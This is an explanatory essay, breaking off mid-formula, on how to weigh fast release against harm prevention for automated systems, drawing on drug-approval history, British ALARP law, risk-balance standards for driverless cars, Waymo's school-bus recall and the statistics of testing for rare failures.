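# Deployment speed versus safety obligations for automated systems that can harm people

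## What is the conflict between releasing quickly and preventing harm?

An automated system is software, or a machine run by software, that acts or decides with little or no human judgment in each case. Examples include a driverless taxi and a program that calculates how many hours of home care a disabled person will get. Organisations that build or buy such systems usually gain from using them early, because they earn money sooner, save on staff and get ahead of rivals. Much of the danger from a system that is not ready falls on other people. But waiting can also hurt people, whenever the new system would have done less damage than the drivers, clerks or older machines it replaces. The dispute is therefore seldom just between safety and profit, and often both releasing the system and delaying it put lives at risk.

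Automated systems that can harm people fall into three groups. The most familiar are machines that move among people, such as driverless cars, delivery robots, and the flight-control software that adjusts an airliner's tail and wings. When they fail, they injure people physically, usually at a known place and time. For cars, the most important release is the removal of the safety driver, the employee who sits at the wheel ready to take over.

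Other systems affect decisions about people's money, care or liberty. Agencies use them to look for benefit fraud, insurers to approve or refuse treatment, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A wrong output can lead to a lost payment or extra months in jail. Release often means an office switches its caseload to new software, without a launch that outsiders would notice.

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write text and computer code and carry out long tasks on a computer. Their developers cannot list every use in advance, so they cannot list every harm. A developer can release a model by opening it to customers over the internet or by publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Once the weights are published, anyone can run a copy and the developer cannot take the model back.

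### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever decides on a release can make two opposite mistakes.

| | Released | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| **System is safe enough** | People get the benefit | Releasing too late: people suffer harm that the system would have prevented |
| **System is not safe enough** | Releasing too early: the system harms people | People escape the harm |

"Safe enough" means that the remaining danger is no higher than the acceptable risk, the level at which a law, profession or organisation allows a system to be used. Where that level should lie is a separate argument. Given some level, the trade-off is simple to write down. Let p be the probability that the system is unsafe, H the harm from releasing an unsafe system, and B the harm that a safe one would prevent during the wait. Releasing now does less expected harm than waiting if

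pH < (1 − p)B

If a system has a probability p of 10 percent of causing harm H, and otherwise produces benefit B, the expected benefit of releasing it exceeds the expected harm as long as H is less than nine times B. This comparison omits the best reason for waiting, which is that more testing may improve the estimate of p. It also treats H and B as if they fell on the same people, which they rarely do.

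In *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 essay on drug regulation, the political scientist David Seidman described how differently politicians see people injured by a drug and people who die waiting for one. The injured can be identified. Newspapers print their pictures, their families testify, and investigators can trace the injury to a particular decision. Patients who die because a good drug is still in testing are statistical victims. There may be thousands of them, but nobody can say which deaths the drug would have prevented. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the 1970s, said that the agency could not find one congressional hearing in its history into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings attacking approvals were too frequent to count.

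This bias does not always favour caution. In Seidman's example, society will spend almost anything to rescue one trapped miner but rather little per life on making mines safer. Automated decisions about benefits may be another exception. A person who wrongly loses a payment may never learn that software was involved, so the victims of a hasty release can be nearly as hard to identify as the victims of delay.

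Advocates of faster release have applied the argument about unseen victims to driverless cars. In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer write of an "invisible graveyard" and blame Congress for failing to pass two bills in 2017 that would have made it easier to put the cars on the road. They open with the more than 278,000 Americans who died in traffic from 2018 to 2024. That figure counts every road death in the period, and Frazier and Thierer concede that the bills would not have prevented them all. Estimating how many deaths the bills would have prevented requires modeling how fast the cars would have spread and improved, as researchers at the RAND Corporation have tried to do.

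### The precedent of drug approval

Much of this way of thinking comes from medicine. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* explains that under a 1938 American law, a company that wanted to sell a new drug sent the agency evidence of its safety, and the application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened.

The next case was thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad also gave for morning sickness. The company seeking to sell it in the United States kept sending what it believed was proof of safety, and Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer reviewing the drug, kept asking for scientifically reliable evidence. About a year later, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe limb defects, which affected thousands of babies. The United States avoided most of this harm, but companies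 could hand out unapproved drugs for "investigational" use with almost no supervision, and Seidman reports that some 20,000 American patients had received thalidomide that way. Ten of the women gave birth to deformed babies. Doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

Congress responded with the 1962 drug amendments. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, the FDA supervised human trials, and no drug could be sold until the agency approved it. Meeting these requirements became expensive. Seidman cites the manufacturer Parke-Davis, whose application for a new preparation in 1938 ran to 27 pages and whose application for an anaesthetic in 1968 filled 167 volumes.

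Was it worth it? The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, answered no. American companies had introduced about 41 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula not sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To find out how much of the fall came from the law, Peltzman fitted a simple model to the years before it:

nₜ = a + bXₜ₋₂ + cPₜ₋₂ − kNₜ₋₁

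In this model, n is the number of new drugs in year t, N is the stock of drugs already introduced, and X and P track prescriptions and spending on doctors two years earlier. Two years was roughly how long a drug then took to develop. The model projected 41 new drugs a year after 1962. Peltzman attributed the entire gap between this projection and the actual number to the amendments.

Peltzman found evidence against the law's supporters, who expected the missing drugs to be useless and therefore no loss. If salesmen had been fooling doctors, he reasoned, demand for a new drug should have dropped as doctors gained experience with it, but it hardly dropped over four years. He therefore put the lost benefit from missing drugs at $300–400 million a year and the cost of weaker price competition at about $50 million. He estimated the avoided waste at $100–150 million on deliberately pessimistic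 assumptions, then cut that figure by more than half. The net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases.

This result is strong but narrower than people often suppose, because the paper expressly excludes drug safety. Peltzman considered safety elsewhere and suggested that Americans would probably be better off accepting a higher chance of another thalidomide in return for faster access to major advances. Seidman calls that comparison highly speculative.

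The FDA's first replies were poor. Its officials told a Senate hearing in 1973 that truly important drugs were arriving as steadily as ever and that Americans were not missing any valuable drug with adequate support for its safety and effectiveness. Seidman points out that the second claim is nearly circular, since the FDA itself decided what support was adequate. In 1974 the head of its drugs bureau conceded that some drugs available only abroad offered real gains. The agency also argued that new drugs had become rarer in Europe too, perhaps because research had hit a plateau. That may explain part of the fall, but not why the United States went from introducing 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 to about half as many in 1966–71. Peltzman took these figures from the pharmacologist William Wardell.

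Eisenberg offered a better reply in *The Role of the FDA in Innovation*, proposing that drug approval makes more sense as a way to get companies to produce information than as a way to protect patients. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski (2018) developed this point in *Dangerous Times*, arguing that a company with a patent has an incentive to pay for favorable evidence about its drug and avoid looking for unfavorable evidence. The FDA's power to keep the drug off the market forces the company to run balanced trials and hand over all the data. Kapczynski cites a study of antidepressants in which 94 percent of the published trials looked positive, while the FDA, which had also seen the unpublished trials, judged 51 percent of all the trials positive.

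If doctors mostly see favorable evidence about a drug, steady demand for it is weak proof that it works, and Peltzman's estimate of waste rests heavily on steady demand. The FDA's later review of older drugs also casts doubt on his estimate. By 1984, the FDA had found about 2,225 of some 3,400 products effective for at least one use, according to agency figures in the FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*. Roughly a third had not passed. Peltzman thought ineffective drugs were much rarer, but he counted only new chemicals, while the review also included the combination products that experts trusted least.

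None of this shows that the FDA had the balance right. From 1992, Congress made the agency review applications faster in exchange for fees from drug companies. *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007) estimated that this change raised social surplus (the combined gain to patients and producers) by $18–31 billion, while any loss of safety cost at most $5.6–16.6 billion. Companies still had to run the trials, so the gain came from reviewing the evidence faster, not from doing without it. But deadlines can also lead to errors. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter told Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) that doubling the penalty for missing a deadline could quadruple the size of the resulting error, or worse.

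### What holds a release back

Some laws apply before release, through either premarket approval or self-certification. Under premarket approval, which is used for drugs, a regulator or an authorised body must agree before anyone may sell or use the product. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the standards and regulators check afterwards, as the United States has long done with cars. The difference matters most when there is little evidence about a product's safety, because a doubtful regulator with approval powers can withhold consent, while under self-certification it has to find the defect after the product is in use. Approval can cover software. *Certified Safe* (2024) reports that the FDA had allowed more than 800 AI-enabled medical devices onto the market by May 2024. The report urges governments to consider a similar regime for the most capable general-purpose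 models and sets out considerable groundwork they would need to do first.

Other law applies after release, chiefly liability, the legal duty to compensate people harmed by one's product or conduct. Liability does not delay release, and it gives companies a reason to be careful even where no regulator has written a rule. Philipson and Sun argue that when a regulator already enforces a high standard, adding lawsuits raises prices without making anyone safer. Kapczynski's account of the painkiller Vioxx suggests how much lawsuits depend on regulators. Nearly 30,000 people brought claims over heart problems, but Merck, the maker, had not designed its original trials to measure that risk. The key evidence came out only because Merck wanted approval for another use and the FDA process pushed it to look for the risk. Someone harmed by a benefits program or a driverless car faces a similar difficulty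 if the company holds all the records.

Professional and organisational norms are the remaining restraint. An engineer may refuse to approve a design because a professional code puts public safety first, and a company may publish a policy on the tests a model must pass before launch. Lawyers call such standards, codes and pledges soft law because they guide conduct but courts do not enforce them directly. Experts can write them faster than a legislature can pass a statute, and in a new field they may be the only rules. But an organisation can usually drop or rewrite its own pledge when keeping it becomes expensive.

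### Why software is a harder case

People have learned to judge drugs and bridges partly because they stay the same. A bridge stands in one place, and its failure hurts the people on or under it. Patients take the same compound that the company tested, and the number of prescriptions grows over months or years, so doctors have some chance of noticing problems.

A company can update its software for every user overnight, and the update may change behaviour that earlier tests covered, so evidence about last month's version is weaker evidence about this month's. Every copy also shares the same flaws. Suppose each car in a fleet of 10,000 has a one in 10,000 chance of a dangerous failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, as they more or less are among human drivers, about one car fails each day on average. If they all come from one bug triggered by a rare condition that affects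 every car at once, nothing happens on almost every day, but when the condition occurs all 10,000 cars fail together. The average is the same, but a year without failures is much weaker evidence of safety in the second case.

Because software can be copied quickly, a company can fix a fault in every car in its fleet as fast as it introduced the fault. This is a fair argument for releasing software earlier than a drug, but it holds only if somebody notices the fault in time and a later fix can limit the harm.

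### Who decides?

Under self-certification, the company often decides whether its driverless car may run on public roads without a safety driver. In *The Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Governance Problem*, the engineer Philip Koopman (2022) calls the question of who makes this decision the most important ethical issue in the field.

Koopman imagines the head of a start-up in the first week of December. Investors will close the company unless it demonstrates a car driving with nobody at the wheel by December 31. The team is clever and the test drives have gone fairly well, but the company has no safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The head of the company guesses that it has a five-in-six chance of completing the demonstration without hurting anyone, the same odds as in Russian roulette. Regulators cannot intervene.

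Cancelling the demonstration costs the boss about $1 billion in expected personal wealth, and all the employees lose their jobs. Going ahead carries a one in six chance of a settlement of a few million dollars, which averages less than a million or so. The boss is therefore replacing H, the harm to whoever gets hit in the inequality above, with the price of a settlement, and B with a billion dollars that has nothing to do with anyone's safety. The demonstration will most likely go well, and then everyone involved can say that it was safe.

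## How much risk is acceptable?

The head of Koopman's imaginary start-up accepted a five-in-six chance that nobody would get hurt. Few people would defend that figure, but it is harder to say what should replace it, since no useful system achieves zero risk. Lawmakers and regulators have mostly relied on three tests, and the same car can pass one and fail another. British safety law requires weighing the cost of each further precaution against the risk it would remove. A German government commission compared driverless cars with human drivers in general, and a recent British statute compares them with good human drivers.

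### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law generally obliges whoever creates a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The standard interpretation comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof of an underground road in a coal mine. Lord Justice Asquith held that the mine's owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and may skip the precaution only if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats this as the key case and says the courts have given little other guidance.

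HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two easy cases. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, and spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. For the cases in between, the rule amounts to requiring a precaution whenever

C ≤ k × N × V

Here C is the cost of the precaution, N is the number of deaths it is expected to prevent, V is the money value of preventing one death, and k is the multiple of the benefit above which the cost counts as grossly disproportionate. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis and the Hand formula that American courts use to judge negligence, k is 1, while under ALARP it is higher.

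Economists call V the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay £2 million to prevent one death on average, so V is £2 million. It is not a price for any particular person's life. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost of a fatal injury at work at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three quarters of that is the human cost, and the rest is financial, such as lost output and medical care.

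Suppose a software fix for a warehouse robot costs £3 million and is expected to prevent half a death, with a death valued at £2 million. The benefit is £1 million, a third of the cost, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the fix. Whether ALARP requires it depends on k. HSE has no formula for k, but it has rules of thumb, which its nuclear inspectors took from evidence HSE gave in the 1980s to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station.

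| Who is at risk | k | Most the company must spend, at £2m a death | The same, at £2.264m a death | Must it pay £3m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | up to 3 | £3.0m | £3.4m | Borderline at the first value, yes at the second |
| The public, at low risk | 2 | £2.0m | £2.3m | No |
| The public, at high risk | 10 | £10.0m | £11.3m | Yes |

HSE's current value lowers the ratio of cost to benefit from 3 to about 2.65, which decides the borderline case in favour of the fix. But the ratio also depends on when the benefits arrive. If the fix averts 0.05 deaths in each of ten years, discounting the later benefits at HSE's effective rate of 1.5 percent a year raises the ratio to about 2.8. The 3.5 percent rate that the Treasury recommends for costs and benefits in general would bring it back above 3, to about 3.1. HSE does not let a company rest its whole case on a calculation like this.

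HSE also sets outer limits, explained in its 2001 policy document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It will not normally tolerate an activity that gives a worker more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year, or a member of the public more than 1 in 10,000, even if reducing the risk would be very expensive. Below about 1 in a million, it regards the risk as broadly acceptable. ALARP matters most between these limits. About 40,000 of some 340 million Americans die on the roads each year, or 1 in 8,500, a risk that would exceed HSE's limit if a factory imposed it on its neighbours.

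The obvious weakness of ALARP is that it depends heavily on k, and nobody can say exactly what k is. This hardly matters in most workplaces, because inspectors just ask whether the company has followed established good practice, but new technology often has none. A high standard at one or two firms does not count as good practice until HSE recognises it, so inspectors cannot simply hold a careless developer to the methods of the most careful one. The rule's legal basis is also weaker than its long use suggests. SHP's *legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it predated the 1974 Act that HSE now enforces.

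Weighting the comparison towards safety makes sense when the sacrifice is only money, but a deeper problem arises when it is also measured in lives. For example, another round of testing might avert one death from a driverless car but delay a service that would have prevented two. With k at 3, and the two deaths counted as part of the cost, the formula would require the delay. An engineer could avoid this by netting the deaths against each other before applying k, but the main question would then shift from the precaution's cost to whether the machine is safer than what it replaces.

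### A positive risk balance

In 2017 an ethics commission of the German transport ministry ruled that licensing automated cars is not justifiable unless they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving" (rule 2, quoted in Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*). The commission called this a positive balance of risks. Its third rule allows technically unavoidable dangers to remain as long as the balance is positive. German carmakers have since treated a positive balance as their main guide to acceptable safety.

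A fair comparison has to cover the same kind of driving. Divide driving into conditions, such as motorways by day or city streets in rain. Let wᵢ be the share of the automated fleet's miles in condition i, aᵢ its rate of harm per mile there, and hᵢ the rate for human drivers there. The balance is positive if

Σ wᵢaᵢ < Σ wᵢhᵢ

A comparison of automated and human drivers must assume the same mix of roads for both. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest, the Pennsylvania Turnpike, according to figures that Koopman and Widen cite. Suppose human drivers kill 4 people per billion miles on the turnpike and 20 on the dangerous roads, and split their miles equally between the two, for an average of 12. An automated car that drives only on the turnpike and kills 6 people per billion miles looks twice as safe as the average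 human driver, but it is 50 percent more dangerous than human drivers on that road.

The comparison also depends on which cars and drivers the baseline includes. The average American car is old and lacks recent safety features, and some drivers are drunk. Whether to include drunk drivers is a policy decision rather than a statistical one. Even with a good baseline, deaths are so rare that a new fleet needs many years, or an enormous number of miles, before anyone can estimate its death rate reliably.

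The comparison is also per mile, so it can miss a rise in total deaths. Koopman raises this problem in a later essay, *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, noting that cheap automated rides will probably make people travel more. If the death rate per mile falls by 20 percent and miles rise by 30 percent, deaths go up by 4 percent, even though the risk balance is positive on every trip. The extra trips do have value to the people who take them.

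### How much safer does the public want machines to be?

The commission asked for less harm but didn't say how much less. One answer is that a small reduction is enough. A RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves (2017) popularised the idea of releasing self-driving cars once they are 10 percent safer than human drivers, because any measurable reduction in harm is worth having early.

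Surveys suggest that the public wants self-driving vehicles to be much safer than human-driven ones. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept different probabilities of a traffic death, in some scenarios from self-driving vehicles and in others from human-driven ones. They then found the probabilities that people accepted at the same rate for both kinds of vehicle. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Koopman and Widen report that self-driving vehicles had to be a hundred times as safe to be broadly acceptable.

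Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) studied why people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. In three studies with 4,566 participants in total, they found that people distrust a machine more than a person who performs equally well, and that most people think they drive better than average. The second finding explains much of the demand for extra safety. Someone with half the average crash risk would be in more danger in a car that is only 1.5 times as safe as the average driver, and would be right to refuse it. But most people cannot be much safer than the median driver, so many who refuse for this reason would be mistaken.

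These numbers are hard to turn into a rule. A person answering a survey gives up nothing by demanding a hundredfold improvement, and a threshold for riding in a car is different from a threshold for letting other people ride in one. Pennsylvania's safest and most dangerous roads also differ by about a factor of four or five, so a company could appear to meet the public's demand just by choosing where to drive.

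### A careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher safety standard than the average driver's. It requires ministers to write a Statement of Safety Principles, framed so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles, which is a version of positive risk balance. To qualify as self-driving, a vehicle must also have an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

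Suppose that drunk, exhausted and reckless people drive 10 percent of all miles and cause 40 percent of the deaths. Everyone else drives the other 90 percent and causes 60 percent of the deaths, so their death rate per mile is two thirds of the average. A car with a death rate 20 percent below the average would pass the German test but fail the British one, which would require a rate at least a third below the average.

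Nobody has measured how often careful and competent drivers crash, and police do not record crashes by how careful the drivers usually are. The Act's standard echoes British traffic law, in which a driver is careless if the driving falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. Courts can apply that test without crash rates because they judge one person's conduct on one occasion, after hearing what happened. For a machine, the standard could describe an overall level of safety, as the wording of the Act suggests, or it could apply to each manoeuvre, so that a car with an excellent record still fails if it does something no careful driver would do.

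Much therefore depends on how the principles define the phrase in terms engineers can test. The Department for Transport called for evidence on the principles in summer 2025 and planned to bring the full regime into force in the second half of 2027.

### Is less harm overall enough?

Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, accept that an automated car should cause less total harm than human drivers in comparable conditions, but they say this is not enough.

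One reason is that other equipment can hide the harm done by automation. Suppose the existing fleet of older cars causes 100 deaths over some distance. New cars with automatic emergency braking would cause 80 with people driving and 90 with the computer driving. The maker could truthfully advertise a 10 percent improvement, even though computer driving caused ten more deaths than human driving would have in the same cars. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. As some evidence for it, they cite an analysis by the researcher Noah Goodall of a feature that automates driving under human supervision. Early adopters crashed an estimated 11 percent more often with the feature on than with it off, though they still did much better than the American fleet as a whole.

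The total also leaves out who gets hurt. Goodall gives the example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians. It saves a net 900 lives, but pedestrians face more danger for the sake of someone else's ride. Koopman and Widen would not allow risk to shift like this onto vulnerable groups such as children, older people and road workers. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the British Act, made a similar recommendation.

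Koopman and Widen's last main objection is that a good average safety record should not excuse negligence. A human driver who runs a red light and kills someone cannot use forty years of safe driving as a defense, and they see no reason to treat a computer's maker differently. They also want safety figures to include crashes that were legally someone else's fault. A robotaxi that brakes for no visible reason may be hit from behind twice as often as a human driver without ever being to blame.

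Koopman combines these points in a thought experiment. Every car in America becomes automated overnight, and annual road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children in marked crosswalks in school zones, hit by speeding cars that have just run a red light. He thinks the public would reject this and would be right to. He proposes instead that a car must meet every one of a set of minimum requirements, so that a very good result on one can't make up for failing another.

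The best reply is that more people die if we refuse a system that saves lives on net. In Koopman's imaginary country, going back to human drivers would spare those 10,000 children and kill 40,000 other people every year, including some children. Those deaths would attract less attention because they would happen in ordinary crashes across the country, just as Seidman found with patients who died waiting for a drug. Koopman and Widen often argue from what the public is likely to accept, which is useful advice for a company that wants to stay in business but does not show that public outrage would be justified. And if every requirement is a veto, any one of them can block a system no matter how many lives it would save.

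I think this reply succeeds if the only choices are to release the car as it is or to ban it, but there are usually other options. The victims in the thought experiment have so much in common that the possible fixes are obvious. The cars could be made to stop at red lights, or kept out of school zones until they do. Either step would save more lives than a ban or an unrestricted release, and the net-harm argument supports such steps when applied separately to each kind of place and time. Shifted risk is harder to deal with, because there may be no easy way to protect the 100 pedestrians and still save the 1,000 occupants. Somebody then has to decide whether it is fair to endanger one group for the benefit of another, which can't be decided by adding up deaths.

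### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, provided a real test of this disagreement. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for school buses but then driving on too soon.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety. The company had designed its software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted what others on the road would do. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus and drove it past to get out of the way.

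The first known case came on September 22. Waymo decided on a fix on October 30 and had installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17, eight weeks after the first case. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asked why the company had not known about the behaviour, or had not dealt with it, before the public complaints. Part of the answer is in the filing. The old features had not caused this problem before the August release. Field monitoring detected the September 22 event, but engineers identified the pattern only in October, when they investigated a rise in the number of cars passing buses.

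The Austin school district, which had documented 19 violations, wanted Waymo off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who ran NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had complied or planned to. The district's police said it had refused, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Waymo announced a recall in early December, but the software was already in place, so the recall was mostly a formal admission of the defect. Its chief safety officer said in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that Waymo's cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, but that the company should still do better around buses.

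If that record is right, the cars passed the German test throughout. They hurt nobody near the buses, so the violations did not change the balance. But the cars failed the careful-and-competent standard if it applies to each manoeuvre, and they failed Koopman and Widen's tests on negligent driving and probably on risk to children. American regulators did not have to choose between these views, because NHTSA can act against an unreasonable risk in one feature of a car, whatever the car's overall crash rate. This let it press for a repair while the fleet kept running, which was better than banning the cars or doing nothing. NHTSA would have had no reason to ask for the repair if it had looked only at total injuries.

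It is harder to say whether Waymo should have stopped operating during school hours. Suppose stopping would have cost £1 million a year. On HSE's figures, ALARP would require stopping if that averted at least one death about every four and a half years with a disproportion factor (k) of 2, or one every 23 years with a k of 10. But stopping would avert deaths only if the human drivers who replaced Waymo's cars drove better around school buses, which is far from certain.

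A case from January 12, 2026, two months after the fix, shows why. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes how an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading students. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another car went by before the assistant wrongly answered no. The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms and one more car followed, so people were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus.

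The incident supports both sides. It suggests that human drivers are a poor baseline around school buses, although investigators picked it because a Waymo was involved, and a single incident is little evidence of how often either kind of driver does this. It also shows that fixing one cause of a behaviour may not end the behaviour. The recall addressed software that judged the car to be in the way, but in January the software stopped the car, requested help and received a wrong answer from a person.

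NHTSA has opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether Waymo's fix for school-bus violations worked. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) dates the opening to November 6. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). News coverage also mentions 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but the Austin school district had already counted 19 in 2025, so that figure is poor evidence about the fix. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and violations lead to citations only when someone notices them and writes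 them up.

The most useful comparison would be between the shares of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars and human drivers illegally pass on the same streets. Waymo's safety board looked at human rates before deciding on the recall, but the filing does not include them. If Waymo's share is lower, the school district's proposal would have made children less safe. If it is higher, Waymo should have kept its cars away from the buses until it had a working fix, however good its record elsewhere.

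Waymo has had similar problems beyond school buses. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles on November 30, 2026, because they had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled them to.

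## What can be known about safety before release, and what does staged release add?

Waymo says it checks every new version of its software against set criteria before release, yet the fault that sent its cars past stopped school buses reached the road in August 2025. More testing might have caught it, but some dangers, including fatal crashes, are so rare that no practical amount of testing would be likely to reveal them. This is a problem for every standard of acceptable risk, because a regulator needs some idea of how often a car will hurt people to weigh a precaution or compare the car with human drivers.

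### Why testing cannot rule out rare harm

Suppose a system causes serious harm with probability F on each trial. A trial might be a mile of driving or a decision on one benefit claim. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without harm is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below F, a tester needs a clean run so long that a system with a rate of F would complete it at most 5 percent of the time:

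(1 − F)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F). Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F when F is small,

n ≈ 3 / F

It therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials to show that a failure happens less than once in 1,000.

In 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven on American roads. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

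Even that requirement is a minimum. A single death during the test would raise it to about 435 million miles, and success would show only that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Suppose the cars' true death rate is 20 percent lower. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80 percent chance of showing at 95 percent confidence that the cars are safer. If the rate were 5 percent lower, the fleet would have to drive 215 billion miles. Human driving would also change during the test. The American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so a company that started a long test then would have been comparing its cars with an outdated rate by the end.

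The test would also delay the release of good cars for too long. A car twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, so a regulator who required this would usually reject it.

Less serious harm is much easier to measure because it is more common. Showing that a car causes no more reported injuries than human drivers takes at least 3.9 million miles without one, and showing the same for reported crashes takes at least 1.6 million. Errors in many office systems are also common enough to measure. If a program wrongly stops 1 payment in 10,000, a random sample of 30,000 cases will very probably include at least one of the errors, and an agency could check that many.

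The formula depends on the trials resembling real use. An AI developer can quickly run a million test conversations, but these are weak evidence of what will happen if customers ask for different things or leave the model working for much longer. The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which is wrong for a fleet whose cars all share the same bug.

### What an update does to the evidence

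A clean safety record is evidence about the software that produced it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) applies this principle strictly, accepting test results as support for a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. A company that followed this rule and updated its cars every month would have to restart its mileage count each time, and would never get near 275 million miles.

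Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety*, a RAND study that began with a request from Uber, looked for a compromise. A company could restart the count only after major updates, but then somebody has to decide which updates are major. The number of changed lines of code is a poor guide, and a company deciding for itself would be tempted to keep a good record and drop a bad one. They suggest a moving average instead:

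Aₙ = W × Dₙ + (1 − W) × Aₙ₋₁

Here D is the rate in the latest period, A is the running average and W is the weight on recent experience. Suppose a car commits 2 traffic violations per 1,000 miles until an update raises the rate to 10. If W is 0.6, the average rises to 6.8 after one period and 8.7 after two, so the problem shows up quickly. For deaths, however, D will be zero in almost every period whether the update was good or bad, so the average can't be used to detect a bad update until somebody has died.

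Safety evidence gathered before conditions changed should still count for something, and statisticians have tried to work out how much. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely through the winter and will now drive in summer. An assessor is 80 percent confident that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 traffic situations in each season, and 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Many detailed sets of beliefs would fit those two statements, so the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer. That way, nobody can get a good result by choosing convenient assumptions.

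After 200 summer trials without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4 percent confident that the summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter trials raises that to 89.9 percent, about as much as 120 more summer trials would in this example. Adding more winter trials soon stops helping, because they don't show whether winter evidence applies to summer.

The software stays the same in that example, but the 2020 study *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* also covers new versions. In one case, a new version needed much more testing even though the old one had driven 69 million miles without a death and the assessor was 80 percent confident that the new one was safer. This was because the assessor had good engineering reasons to trust the old design, but believed only that the new one was probably an improvement. A company can avoid the extra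 testing by examining the new design as carefully as it did the old one, which takes time.

It would help if engineers could tell which updates were minor, but this is hard when a change to one feature can disrupt another, as happened with Waymo's August 2025 release.

### Simulation and warning signs

Because road testing is so slow, developers do much of it in simulation. They can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without endangering anyone, and rerun the whole set whenever the software changes. What they learn can be written as

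harm per mile = Σ fᵢpᵢ + u

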